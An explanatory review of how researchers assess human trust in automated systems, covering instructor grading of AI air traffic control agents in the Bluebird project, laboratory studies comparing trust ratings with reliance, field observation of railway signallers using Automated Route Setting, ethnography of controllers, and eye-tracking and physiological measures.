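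Instructors distinguish between keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they will stay apart. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that would keep the aircraft separated even if no further instructions followed. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet, and another, at 28,000 feet on a crossing track, needs to climb to 32,000. A controller could clear the second aircraft to climb all the way, because at its usual climb rate it would be well above the first before their paths cross. This would usually work, but if the pilot responded late or the aircraft was heavy, it would be passing through 30,000 feet as their paths crossed. The controller could instead clear it to 29,000 feet and give it the rest of the climb after the two have passed. If the radio then failed, the second aircraft would level off and pass safely 1,000 feet below the first.

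Both methods may produce a run without any loss of separation, so a program that counted only such losses would give them the same score. An instructor can tell them apart because she judges each instruction by what could have followed from it. This also guards against hindsight, since a risky instruction is still judged risky when the outcome is safe. It gives observers more evidence too, because a count of incidents would not have included any of Hawk's seven faults.

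### How far do the instructors agree?

Carvell and colleagues tested how closely instructors agree in their grades, since grades that depend on who is watching would be of little use. They replayed 19 scenarios in the digital twin, each about thirty minutes long, some controlled by human trainees and others by agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each scenario.

The team reported two measures of agreement. Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, and the average over pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement in the whole group at once. If *m* instructors rank *n* runs, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each run's total rank and the average total, then

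W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

W is 1 when all the instructors give the same ranking, and here it was 0.64. W and the average rho are not independent evidence, because when everyone ranks the same runs the average rho equals (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of instructors. With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies an average rho of 0.58. Seven instructors who graded at random would have an average W of about 0.14, so 0.64 should be compared with 0.14 rather than zero. Carvell and colleagues made a similar comparison by shuffling the grades many times, and found clearly higher agreement in the real grades than in the shuffled ones.

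Rankings don't reflect differences in severity. Two instructors can have a rho of 1 even if one of them always grades one level lower. So the team also calculated intraclass correlations, including a version that accounts for these differences, and got similar results.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, which is fair for the group as a whole, but a single instructor's grades are still rather noisy. Treating instructors as questionnaire items in the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a rough estimate of how much extra observers improve consistency. With an average correlation of 0.59, the combined grades of three instructors would have a consistency of about 0.81, and those of seven about 0.91. An organisation that wanted to rely on the grades alone would do well to have several people watch each run. The Bluebird exam depends less on having several observers because the assessor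 can examine the reasons behind every grade.

The instructors agreed with one another about as well on the agents as on the trainees. This suggests that they could apply a standard meant for people to a machine, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn set out to explain why controllers in an earlier project had sometimes rejected their own past solutions to a conflict when they mistakenly believed they came from automation. Controllers who react this way would agree with one another and still judge the machine unfairly. A simple remedy is to use replays and hide whether a person or a machine was in control, at least where the style of control doesn't reveal it.

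Style can also work in a system's favour. In the earlier project, controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own way of solving the conflict. Hawk's individual runs scored higher than Falcon's for controlling in January, and Carvell and colleagues attributed this to Hawk's more recognisable techniques. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. The instructors' preference is surely partly justified, because people who work with a controller need to be able to predict what she will do. But observers may also mark down a good solution only because they would not have thought of it.

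### What the grades are evidence of

Machine Basic Training measures expert judgement of competence. The instructor's verdict is her perception of the agent's trustworthiness, and because it follows a detailed standard and comes with reasons, it is also good evidence of how trustworthy the agent actually is. It does not measure her trust, because nobody asks her whether she would rely on the agent. She could grade its planning as satisfactory and still not want it used in her own sector. Researchers would have to ask her about that separately, perhaps with the question from EUROCONTROL's trust index about whether controllers would work live traffic with the tools.

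Even her answer to that would be a prediction, because an observer faces no consequences if the agent makes a mistake in Medway. She only has to record it, whereas a controller who accepted the same instruction on shift would have to separate two real aircraft and might face an investigation.

The observer can also give the system more attention than a user can. She can spend the full thirty minutes looking for faults, while a controller using a decision-support tool has to judge its suggestions between radio calls. An instructor who spots a risky climb in an exam may overestimate how reliably anyone would spot it at work. She also can't override the agent, so her grades don't measure whether she would step in at the right moment or too often. Experiments that compare watching with using are needed to find out how much judgements change once people start using a system.

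Observers also judge only the version of the system they see. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation trade association CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that one Bluebird agent was too slow to take the exam in real time, so the team limited how far ahead it could plan. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon says the assessment, taken together with analytical results, showed that the underlying design was sound and that processing power was the real problem. The low grades fairly described what the instructor saw, but the instructor could not have told from watching alone whether the method was bad or the computer was too slow.

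A simulator can mislead observers in a similar way if its aircraft fly differently from those in the original exercises. To check this, Carvell and colleagues fed trainees' instructions from the college's simulator into the digital twin and compared the flight paths. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. In the least accurate of the three exams, 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the team checked the rest by hand. The observers were therefore judging very nearly the intended problems. However, Medway is a training sector and doesn't include the unexpected events of real traffic.

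Despite these limits, watching a system is a sensible first step. In an hour and a half of simulated traffic per exam, the instructors found repeated safety weaknesses in Hawk and Falcon that would have ruled out any trial with live traffic. They judged the same cases and could explain what was wrong. A good grade would be less conclusive than these bad ones, because a system that looks competent to an attentive expert may still be hard to use well.

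### From walkthroughs to live traffic

Bluebird's researchers have since shown controllers more of an agent's reasoning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Before giving an instruction, Mallard simulates its effects, including what would happen if the aircraft received no further instructions for fifteen minutes. Instructors apply a similar test when they ask whether separation is ensured.

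Active UK controllers and instructors reviewed Mallard in structured walkthroughs. The researchers showed them example conflicts and the ranked list of strategies Mallard chooses from, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or having one descend. The experts said that its logic broadly matched familiar ways of reasoning and that its manoeuvres were sound for the conflicts they saw. They also suggested changes to the ranking. A walkthrough can uncover a bad rule that happened to do no harm in a particular run, which is hard to spot from the radar picture alone. But these were selected examples and simplified scenarios, and Mallard has yet to take the full exam. The experts' approval is a reason to test Mallard further, but it is little evidence of how the system would cope with a busy sector.

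The project has also planned a live trial in shadow mode for 2026. As Karp and Iannotta describe it, an agent would receive real-time flight data and instruct digital copies of the aircraft, while controllers at the London centre handled the real ones. The data would flow only one way, so nothing the agent did could reach the operations room. Researchers would then compare the agent's performance with the controllers'. The comparison would depend heavily on the digital twin, because once the agent's instructions differed from the controllers', its aircraft would follow paths that no real aircraft had flown. NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports two awards for the project but no results from the live trial.

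An earlier Bluebird trial gave controllers a more active part. An agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London, while human controllers directed recorded traffic in the sector above and then commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", and the controllers' comments on details such as a wrongly shaped sector helped the developers make the digital twin more realistic. The digital twin also lets controllers question an agent, inspect its planned manoeuvres and take over individual aircraft, as Pepper and colleagues explain. A controller in the next sector is still not using the agent's advice, but she is no longer as detached as an examiner, because she has to deal with any aircraft it sends her at the wrong height.

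## What changes when operators work alongside the system?

An operator works alongside a system when she does her task with it, in a simulator or on the job, and can accept, override or ignore its output. She then has to judge that output while doing the rest of her work, and deal with the system's mistakes. Researchers can also record what she does with each suggestion and compare this with her trust ratings.

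### Does using a system change people's trust in it?

Few researchers have compared watching a system with using it. Montague, Lee and Xu (2015), in *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems*, put 54 students into 27 pairs and gave each pair one computer. The active user had the joystick and keyboard, while the passive user could only watch and talk. The pair had to respond to lights and dials, keep a moving target in the centre of the screen, and run eight pumps to keep two tanks at the right level. Each pair did three six-minute trials: a normal one, a harder one, and one in which some of the pumps were out of control. After each trial, both students separately filled in the Jian trust scale.

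Average trust was lower with the faulty pumps than in the normal trial. Active and passive users' ratings did not differ significantly, either overall or in how they changed between trials.

This is weak evidence that watching a system and using it lead to the same trust. With only 27 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The passive users sat next to their partners, talked to them and shared responsibility for the result, so they were much more involved than an instructor watching a replay. Montague and colleagues suspect that the partners adjusted their trust together.

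A later experiment in the same project found some signs that active users' trust depended more on their own dispositions, such as anxiety about computers, while passive users' trust depended more on how their partner got on with the technology and with them. If this holds for operators, an observer's trust may depend partly on the person she is watching.

Many operators supervise a system and step in when they see a reason to. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, studied twelve people in this position. A simulated system classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not, with two new classifications every 30 seconds. Participants could let a classification stand or open the data and review it. They also had to choose places for the satellites to photograph, so each review took attention away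 from that task. Over four sessions, they worked with four versions of the system, which were right either 67% or 84% of the time and used either terse or natural language.

The researchers collected 2,304 observations and built a statistical model to predict participants' trust ratings from their bodily signals, eye movements, button presses and background. The model accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings on trials the researchers had not used to build it. Those trials came from the same twelve people, so the model may do worse with a new operator. Everyone supervised the system in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether supervising leads to more or less trust than watching.

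In another experiment, eighty people worked with a virtual agent on a simulated search and rescue task, and the agent made an error partway through. Trust later returned to its earlier level except in teams whose members could or had to act jointly with the agent. An error may therefore reduce trust for longer when people depend on the system to do their own work.

No published study appears to compare watching and using the same system among professional operators. An organisation that uses observers' verdicts to predict users' trust is therefore relying on an assumption that nobody has properly tested.

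### What can researchers record?

Most studies of joint work record one or more of five behaviours.

| Behaviour | What researchers record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How often the operator follows a warning or suggestion | She may have reached the same decision without it |
| Delegation | How often, or for how long, she leaves a task to the system | She may have no time to do it herself |
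| Override | How often she rejects the output or takes back control | She may trust the system but know something it does not |
| Verification | How often she looks at the system or checks its output against other data | Her training may require it |
| Response time | How long she takes to act on the output | She may be dealing with something else |

Compliance is the easiest measure to count and perhaps the easiest to misread. Suppose a controller and her conflict tool would independently choose the same solution 80% of the time. A log would then show 80% compliance even if she never looked at the tool. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about cases where the person and the system happen to agree.

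Researchers can get around this by asking for a decision before they show the advice. They then count only the cases in which the two disagree, and calculate the switch rate, which is the share of those cases in which the person changes to the system's answer. When the advice is a number, they can use a measure called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

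If a controller plans to turn an aircraft by 10 degrees, the tool suggests 30, and she settles on 20, the weight is 0.5. *Whether to trust* (2024) points out that such measures capture only people's intentions, which they may not act on. A controller might accept a suggestion on the screen and then give the pilot a different instruction. The method is also artificial, since controllers don't normally commit to an answer before looking at their tools.

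Verification is more closely related to trust, at least when checking takes only a glance. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated system less often when they trusted its performance more. Trust in its process or purpose made no clear difference. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and eye movements towards the automation. This average rests on three correlations from two studies, one of which had six participants, and leaves out a study in which people had to click to see more information. Including that study weakens the average to −0.14.

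### False alarms and misses

Researchers who study warnings use "reliance" in a narrower sense. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* explains that Meyer distinguished it from compliance. An operator complies if she acts as though the problem is real when an alarm sounds, and relies on the system if she takes its silence to mean that all is well. Many writers use "dependence" for the two together. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second behaviour, since "reliance" usually covers both.

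The distinction matters because a warning system can give false warnings or miss real problems, and designers usually have to accept more of one error to reduce the other. A conflict tool that warns of every pair of aircraft with even a small chance of coming too close will miss very few conflicts, but most of its warnings may be false. A controller soon learns to finish what she is doing before she looks at the next warning, so her compliance falls, though she can still take the tool's silence as a good sign. If the tool warns only when a conflict is nearly certain, she has good reason to act on every warning at once, but she can no longer assume that silence means safety and has to keep searching the traffic herself.

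In two experiments by Dixon and Wickens, people flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the drone's systems. Their model links false alarms to lower compliance (responding to alarms) and misses to lower reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). In related work that Patton describes, people whose aid often missed problems looked at the automated task more often while the aid was silent.

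A log of responses to warnings does not show whether an operator relies on the system's silence, because she presses no buttons when she does. To detect that reliance, researchers have to track her eyes, measure how well she does her other tasks, or see whether she notices a problem that the system has missed.

### How does trust change with experience?

Muir and Moray, whose trust ratings many later researchers borrowed, ran two experiments in the 1990s in which operators supervised a simulated process plant and could run parts of it automatically or by hand. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. By analogy, a controller who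 receives a bad warning may doubt the same tool's suggestions but trust her radar as much as before.

In a similar experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rated their trust after every trial. One pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial from the plant's output, whether there was a fault, and trust on the previous trial. Because each rating depends partly on the last one, in this model a failure continues to affect trust after the pump is working again.

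Failures were rare in that experiment, so they may have had a large effect because they were surprising. They were common in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the memory experiment with 75 people. Its automated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. In each trial people chose an answer, saw the aid's advice, chose again and learned whether they were right. They then rated their trust, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

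| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. If these changes stayed the same size, an aid would have to be right about three times in four to keep trust where it was. They can't stay the same size for long, because trust in a very reliable aid would soon pass 100. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also notes that people's trust tends to stabilise as they gain experience with the same automation.

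The consequences of the advice mattered too. People lost more trust when bad advice led them to abandon a right answer than when they resisted it, even though the aid's mistake was the same. They gained more trust from good advice when their own first answer had been wrong. This is one reason to doubt that observers and users will react alike. Someone who watches a system in shadow mode never experiences the worst case in the table, because she makes no decision that its advice could change.

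Trust can recover after a failure, though perhaps not completely. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people's trust rose at first, fell drastically once they saw that the automation was imperfect, and rose again when it worked well again, though typically by less than the first time. People also started from very different levels of trust, so a model of the average person may not describe any particular operator well. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a study using a simulated agricultural vehicle, found lower trust when errors were more recent. A rating at the end of a shift may therefore depend heavily on what happened in the last hour.

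### Do trust ratings predict what operators do?

If trust guides behaviour, people who report more trust in a system should use it more. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use, and many researchers have since treated reliance as a measure of trust. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people was quite low.

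A chapter of Patton's dissertation lists 25 correlations, from ten publications, between people's trust ratings and their compliance with, reliance on or use of automation. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average about 0.15. At that average, trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If we picked two operators at random, the one who trusted the system more would also rely on it more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (assuming that both measures follow a bell curve).

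The highest correlation in the list, 0.71, comes from one of Muir and Moray's experiments. With only six people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so this result provides very little evidence by itself. Another correlation in the list, from the same publication, is −0.16.

The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.15, because random error in either measure weakens the observed one. If trust ratings and behaviour each had a reliability of 0.7, for example, a true correlation of 0.21, which is still low, would show up as 0.15. It may matter more that people in an experiment often use identical systems, which removes one of the main reasons for their trust to differ. The average also combines reliance on silence with compliance, although a given type of error can affect the two differently.

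Experiments that change the system avoid some of these problems. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people online to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. The researchers excluded people who did little better than chance, which left 80 of the original 139.

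The switch rate followed the aid's reliability, rising by about two percentage points per block in one group and falling by about three in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust.

Another possible explanation is that people could switch more often with a better aid because it challenged more of their doubtful answers, even if they had not noticed that it was better. When the aid is always right, it disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. When it is right half the time, many of the disagreements come after people have answered correctly. People also had little chance to notice that an aid was better, since they did not learn during the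 experiment which answers were right.

The lack of feedback may explain why the result differs from the broader pattern. In the reliability experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, when systems became more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. So ratings can change more or less than behaviour, depending on what people can find out about the system.

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that similar trust ratings can go with different behaviour. In the experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount for both, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the one prone to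 false alarms. The trust ratings alone would have shown that the aids had a problem, but not whether people were ignoring warnings or searching for conflicts the aid had missed.

### Why do trust and reliance come apart?

One reason is that operators compare the system with themselves, which is why Lee and Moray asked about self-confidence as well as trust. They found that people tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Patton also found more use of automation when trust was high relative to self-confidence, in experiments where people managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships. In a study that Patton cites, people who did a task by hand before trying the automation were more confident in themselves than people who started with the automation. Experienced controllers have done their job by hand for years, so they may be slower to use a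 new tool than students who trust it equally.

Task difficulty can also affect reliance without affecting trust, as when a busy controller accepts suggestions she has no time to question. The evidence for this is mixed. In Patton's warehouse experiment, making the task harder did not change how much people used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In the first ship experiment, which had four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the next experiment, use depended on how demanding the task felt. Researchers who make a task harder should therefore check that operators notice the difference.

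The effort needed to check a warning can also affect how operators respond to it. If a tool shows the predicted paths of two aircraft next to its warning, the controller can check the warning at a glance. If she has to open another window and do the calculation herself, she may accept the warning unchecked or ignore it, regardless of how much she trusts the tool. Researchers who compare two tools may then mistake a difference in display design for a difference in trust.

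Rules can make reliance almost independent of trust. Where procedures require operators to follow an alert, near-perfect compliance mostly shows that they follow procedures. Similarly, compulsory checks, such as those UK controllers make, don't indicate distrust. *Whether to trust* notes that operators may also trust a system but hold back from relying on it because they fear how others will judge them. It adds that reliance can be stronger when people are free to choose and can compare the system's recommendation with a human alternative. Participants in experiments usually have more freedom than operators at work, so the link between trust and reliance may be even weaker in a control room. Trust and reliance also differ among experienced operators, and a 2026 US Army study of aviators concluded that trust questionnaires alone were not enough to predict their use of automation.

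### Could trust still guide each operator's behaviour?

Trust and acceptance can be strongly linked within each person even when they are weakly correlated across people. Suppose controller A rates her trust at 70 on one day and 90 on another, and accepts 60% and 70% of the tool's suggestions. Controller B rates hers at 40 and 60 and accepts 80% and 90%, because her sector is busier. Across the two controllers, higher average trust goes with lower acceptance, but each accepts more suggestions on the day she trusts the tool more.

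Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, come closer to testing this. Doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms, and lay people answered science questions, each with advice from a simulated AI assistant. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When people disagreed with the assistant, they switched to its answer more often if their last trust rating was higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. When their trust was higher, they accepted more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

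These correlations are not comparable with Patton's 0.15, although they look far stronger. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust level, and correlated each level with its average switch rate. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If people switched 40% of the time at a trust level of 4, 50% at 6 and 60% at 8, the averages would correlate perfectly with trust, although trust would still be a poor guide to any single decision. Pooling also mixes the effect of changes in one doctor's trust with lasting differences between doctors.

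*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers calculated each participant's average trust rating and subtracted it from her rating on each task:

within-person trust = rating on this task − the person's average rating

They then put the average and the difference into a statistical model of how much people chose to delegate. The average shows whether more trusting people delegate more, and the difference shows whether a person delegates more when her trust is higher than usual.

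Even a strong within-person link would not prove that trust causes reliance. After a run of good suggestions, a controller may report more trust and also accept more suggestions, and either change could have happened without the other. Holland and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour while their average trust ratings stayed flat, which suggests that the link can be missing even when researchers measure trust and behaviour repeatedly. Researchers who collect only one rating from each controller at the end of a trial can't look for the link.

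## What can researchers learn by watching operators at work?

Most experiments on trust and reliance test people who have used a system for a few hours at most. Operators at work may have used theirs for years, and their mistakes have real consequences. In field observation, a researcher watches operators during a normal shift and records what they do. The researcher can't control what happens, and has to work out how much of the operators' behaviour is related to trust.

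### Do signallers who trust automation leave it alone?

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed signallers on the UK railway, who set the routes that trains take and decide which train goes first when some are late. On parts of the network, a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS) does most of this work. It follows the timetable and can run every scheduled train in normal conditions. ARS acts without the signaller's approval, so it goes further than decision support, but the signaller remains responsible for the result.

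ARS does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects a poor choice can set the route first, block ARS from one section of track, or switch it off. Signallers rarely switch ARS off but often intervene briefly, so these interventions are a better guide to reliance than whether the system is on.

The team chose eight workstations in four signalling centres and observed each one three times, always from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so that the signallers at a given workstation would face nearly the same trains. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two sessions each, so the 24 observations covered 21 people. All were men who had worked with ARS for at least five years.

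Every five seconds the observer noted what the signaller was doing, which comes to 1,080 codes per session.

| Activity | What the observer counted | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | Consulting timetables or information about delays | 11% | 3–23% |
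| Intervening | Setting routes or giving other commands | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | Calls and conversations about current traffic | 8% | 0–21% |

Signallers at one centre also watched cameras at level crossings, which accounts for most of the remaining time. Interventions typically lasted six to eight seconds, so 9% of a session is roughly sixty interventions.

To test the coding scheme, the team trained a second researcher and compared the two sets of codes, which agreed 80% of the time. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially about something as common as monitoring. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

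κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.65, which implies that the coders would have agreed about 43% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.65 is good enough for comparing how signallers divide their time, though some behaviour was hard to read. In a pilot study, the team had noticed five levels of monitoring, ranging from staring at one spot with a hand on the trackerball to leaning back with hands behind the head. When a signaller leaned back like this, the observer couldn't tell whether he was looking at the screens at all. Five levels were too many to code in real time, so the main study separated only active monitoring (sitting up) from passive monitoring (sitting back).

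Signallers with almost identical traffic spent their time very differently. Balfe and colleagues concluded that how much signallers monitored and intervened depended more on the individual than on the workstation. However, one man intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation. Trains reportedly ran smoothly on both days, and the team could not explain the difference. Some of the apparent variation between individuals may therefore be day-to-day variation.

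### How strong is the link with trust?

After the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Most concerned qualities such as its reliability, competence and predictability, and the last was "I trust ARS". Responses to this last statement were neutral overall, though three signallers strongly disagreed. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Only one chose to work without it, so experienced operators can evidently use a system every day without trusting it much.

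Balfe and colleagues expected signallers with less trust to monitor more, intervene more and have less quiet time. They left out repeat observations and two badly disrupted sessions, then sorted the remaining 19 signallers into low, medium and high groups for each activity. They compared each one with the others at the same workstation, a sensible way to allow for differences in traffic.

The eight signallers who intervened least reported more trust in ARS than the five who intervened most. They were also more likely to say that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions, and that they could rely on it. In all, the two groups differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements. Signallers with a lot of quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. Signallers who monitored a lot did not differ on any statement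 from those who monitored little.

These groups are very small, with eight people in one and five in the other. Low and high interveners differed in overall trust by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is large, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.7. The team also made many comparisons. Nineteen statements and three activities give 57 tests, and about three of them would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Nine were significant, but people who agree with one favourable statement tend to agree with others, so chance findings would also come in clusters. None of the nine would remain significant after a standard correction for 57 tests. The significant differences were all in the direction the team had predicted, which counts in their favour.

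Even if the link between trust and intervention is real, trust may not cause it. ARS doesn't show what it will do next, so a signaller who can predict it knows when to leave it alone, while one who can't may set routes himself to be safe. Understanding would then reduce interventions directly, and the trust rating might follow from that. Alternatively, a signaller may rate ARS lower because he has just spent ninety minutes correcting it.

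Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent a system is, but here understanding separated the groups best. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real, safety-critical automation may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that everyone agreed ARS performs well in normal conditions, so agreement on that point couldn't distinguish the groups. Competence may therefore matter a great deal to signallers without explaining the differences between them.

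### What does ethnography add?

Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of observation shows what happens but not why. They asked signallers about their interventions afterwards, but the codes entered every five seconds could not record reasons. Ethnographers give more weight to reasons, so they watch people in their normal surroundings and talk with them to learn how they make sense of their own work.

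For their study of UK air traffic control, Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers at work, sat in on simulator training and held discussions that averaged about an hour. They recorded and transcribed the discussions, then looked for recurring themes.

One theme was that controllers have to learn which warnings to ignore. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that you had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". An observer with a coding sheet would see a controller look at a warning and do nothing, but could not tell whether the controller had missed it, distrusted the tool, or recognised a familiar kind of false alarm.

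Controllers also decide when to check a tool by recognising unusual cases in which it has misled them or a colleague, and by drawing on what they know about how it works. When in doubt, they compare its output with their other tools. Procter and Rouncefield describe the resulting trust as "practical, conditional and embedded in their everyday work". On this account, checking a tool is part of trusting it, and a controller who checks in exactly the right cases may look more distrustful in a log than one who never checks.

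Controllers learn much of this from colleagues. They work in watches, groups that share the same shift pattern, and pick up tips by seeing how others use the tools. One controller said that "different watches use things in different ways". An organisation that tests a new tool with a single watch may therefore learn as much about that watch's habits as about the tool.

The researchers found that trust between controllers is similarly conditional. When a controller works with an experienced colleague whose style she knows, she may leave more of the arrangements for handing over an aircraft unspoken. With someone newly qualified, she spells out her intentions and works more formally, though she still trusts their training. A count of conversations would show that she talked more to one colleague than the other, but only someone who knew the work would see the difference as a sign of trust.

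Ethnography can't establish how common these practices are. Twelve controllers described what they do, and the researchers chose which remarks to publish. Readers also can't turn the controllers' figures into error rates. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts were spurious, while another thought 90% of what the tool did was right. The published quotations leave out the tools' names, so the two may have been talking about different tools. They may also have been talking about different sectors or speaking loosely. To find out whether controllers ignore the right warnings, researchers would have to compare the controllers' decisions with records of which warnings were real.

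Ethnography and counts of operators' actions work better together. If an ethnographer learns that controllers distrust a tool's warnings about climbing aircraft, observers can then count how often controllers who say they verify those warnings actually do so.

### Do people look less at a system they trust?

Balfe and colleagues' observer could not tell what a signaller was looking at when he leaned back. Eye trackers can show this, using cameras that record many times a second where a person is looking. Researchers mark out the part of the display that belongs to the automated system, then measure how often and for how long the person looks there.

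Researchers can measure how much operators look at a system, on the reasoning that people who trust it feel less need to check on it. Kohn and colleagues treat gaze as a physical sign of monitoring, and cite an argument that it reflects trust more directly than many other behavioural measures do. They say a glance counts only if trust in the system is relevant at that moment. The method works best when the system has its own area of the screen. UK air traffic controllers see conflict warnings and radar data through the same equipment, so a controller looking at two converging aircraft could be checking the warning or monitoring the traffic as usual. Kohn and colleagues add that attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements, rather than the amount of looking, have given inconsistent results.

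Sato and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the idea that people look less at a system whose performance they trust. The relationship is probably modest, since Patton's average correlation of −0.31 between trust and eye movements would mean that trust accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in looking.

Operators' trust in a system can also rise over time as they look less at the task it helps with. In *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people did a tracking task in three sessions while a warning system that was right 70% of the time helped them monitor some gauges. Over the sessions, their trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the gauges less. This fits the theory, but repeated practice could have separately raised trust and reduced looking. They may have looked less because they were bored or had learned how often they needed to check.

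Sometimes a person who looks less at a system also trusts it less. In one flight-simulation experiment, people gave a warning system lower trust ratings when their tracking task was harder, although the system was equally reliable in both conditions. The researchers suggested that people had less attention to spare for the system and so misjudged its performance. An observer who took a lack of looking as a sign of trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion about these people. A follow-up experiment found this pattern only weakly, and found the reverse among people who thought that poor performance would take up more of their time.

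Difficult conditions can also make people look at an automated system more often. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, a study of people working with automated teammates, found that people looked back at the teammate more often in more complex environments and less often when the teammate was more versatile. A controller who keeps looking back at her conflict tool may be worried about it or may just be handling a difficult sector.

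Training and habit also affect how operators monitor a system. None of the railway signallers left his workstation for as long as three minutes, whether or not he trusted ARS. The evidence linking gaze to trust comes mostly from laboratory participants without these habits, so the link may be weaker among professionals.

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics* aims to use eye movements to classify people who supervise automation as trusting it too much, too little or about right. To do this, researchers also need to know how well the automation performs. An operator who rarely looked at a system would be right to do so if it hardly ever failed, but would be taking a risk if it failed often.

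### Can bodily signals reveal trust?

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* argues for measuring bodily responses because two operators who accept the same recommendation may think very differently of the system. Sensors can also record continuously.

*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) reviewed eleven studies that tried to change people's trust while recording their brain activity. Most used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. All the EEG studies that varied a system's reliability found more activity around the top and front of the head when trust was lower.

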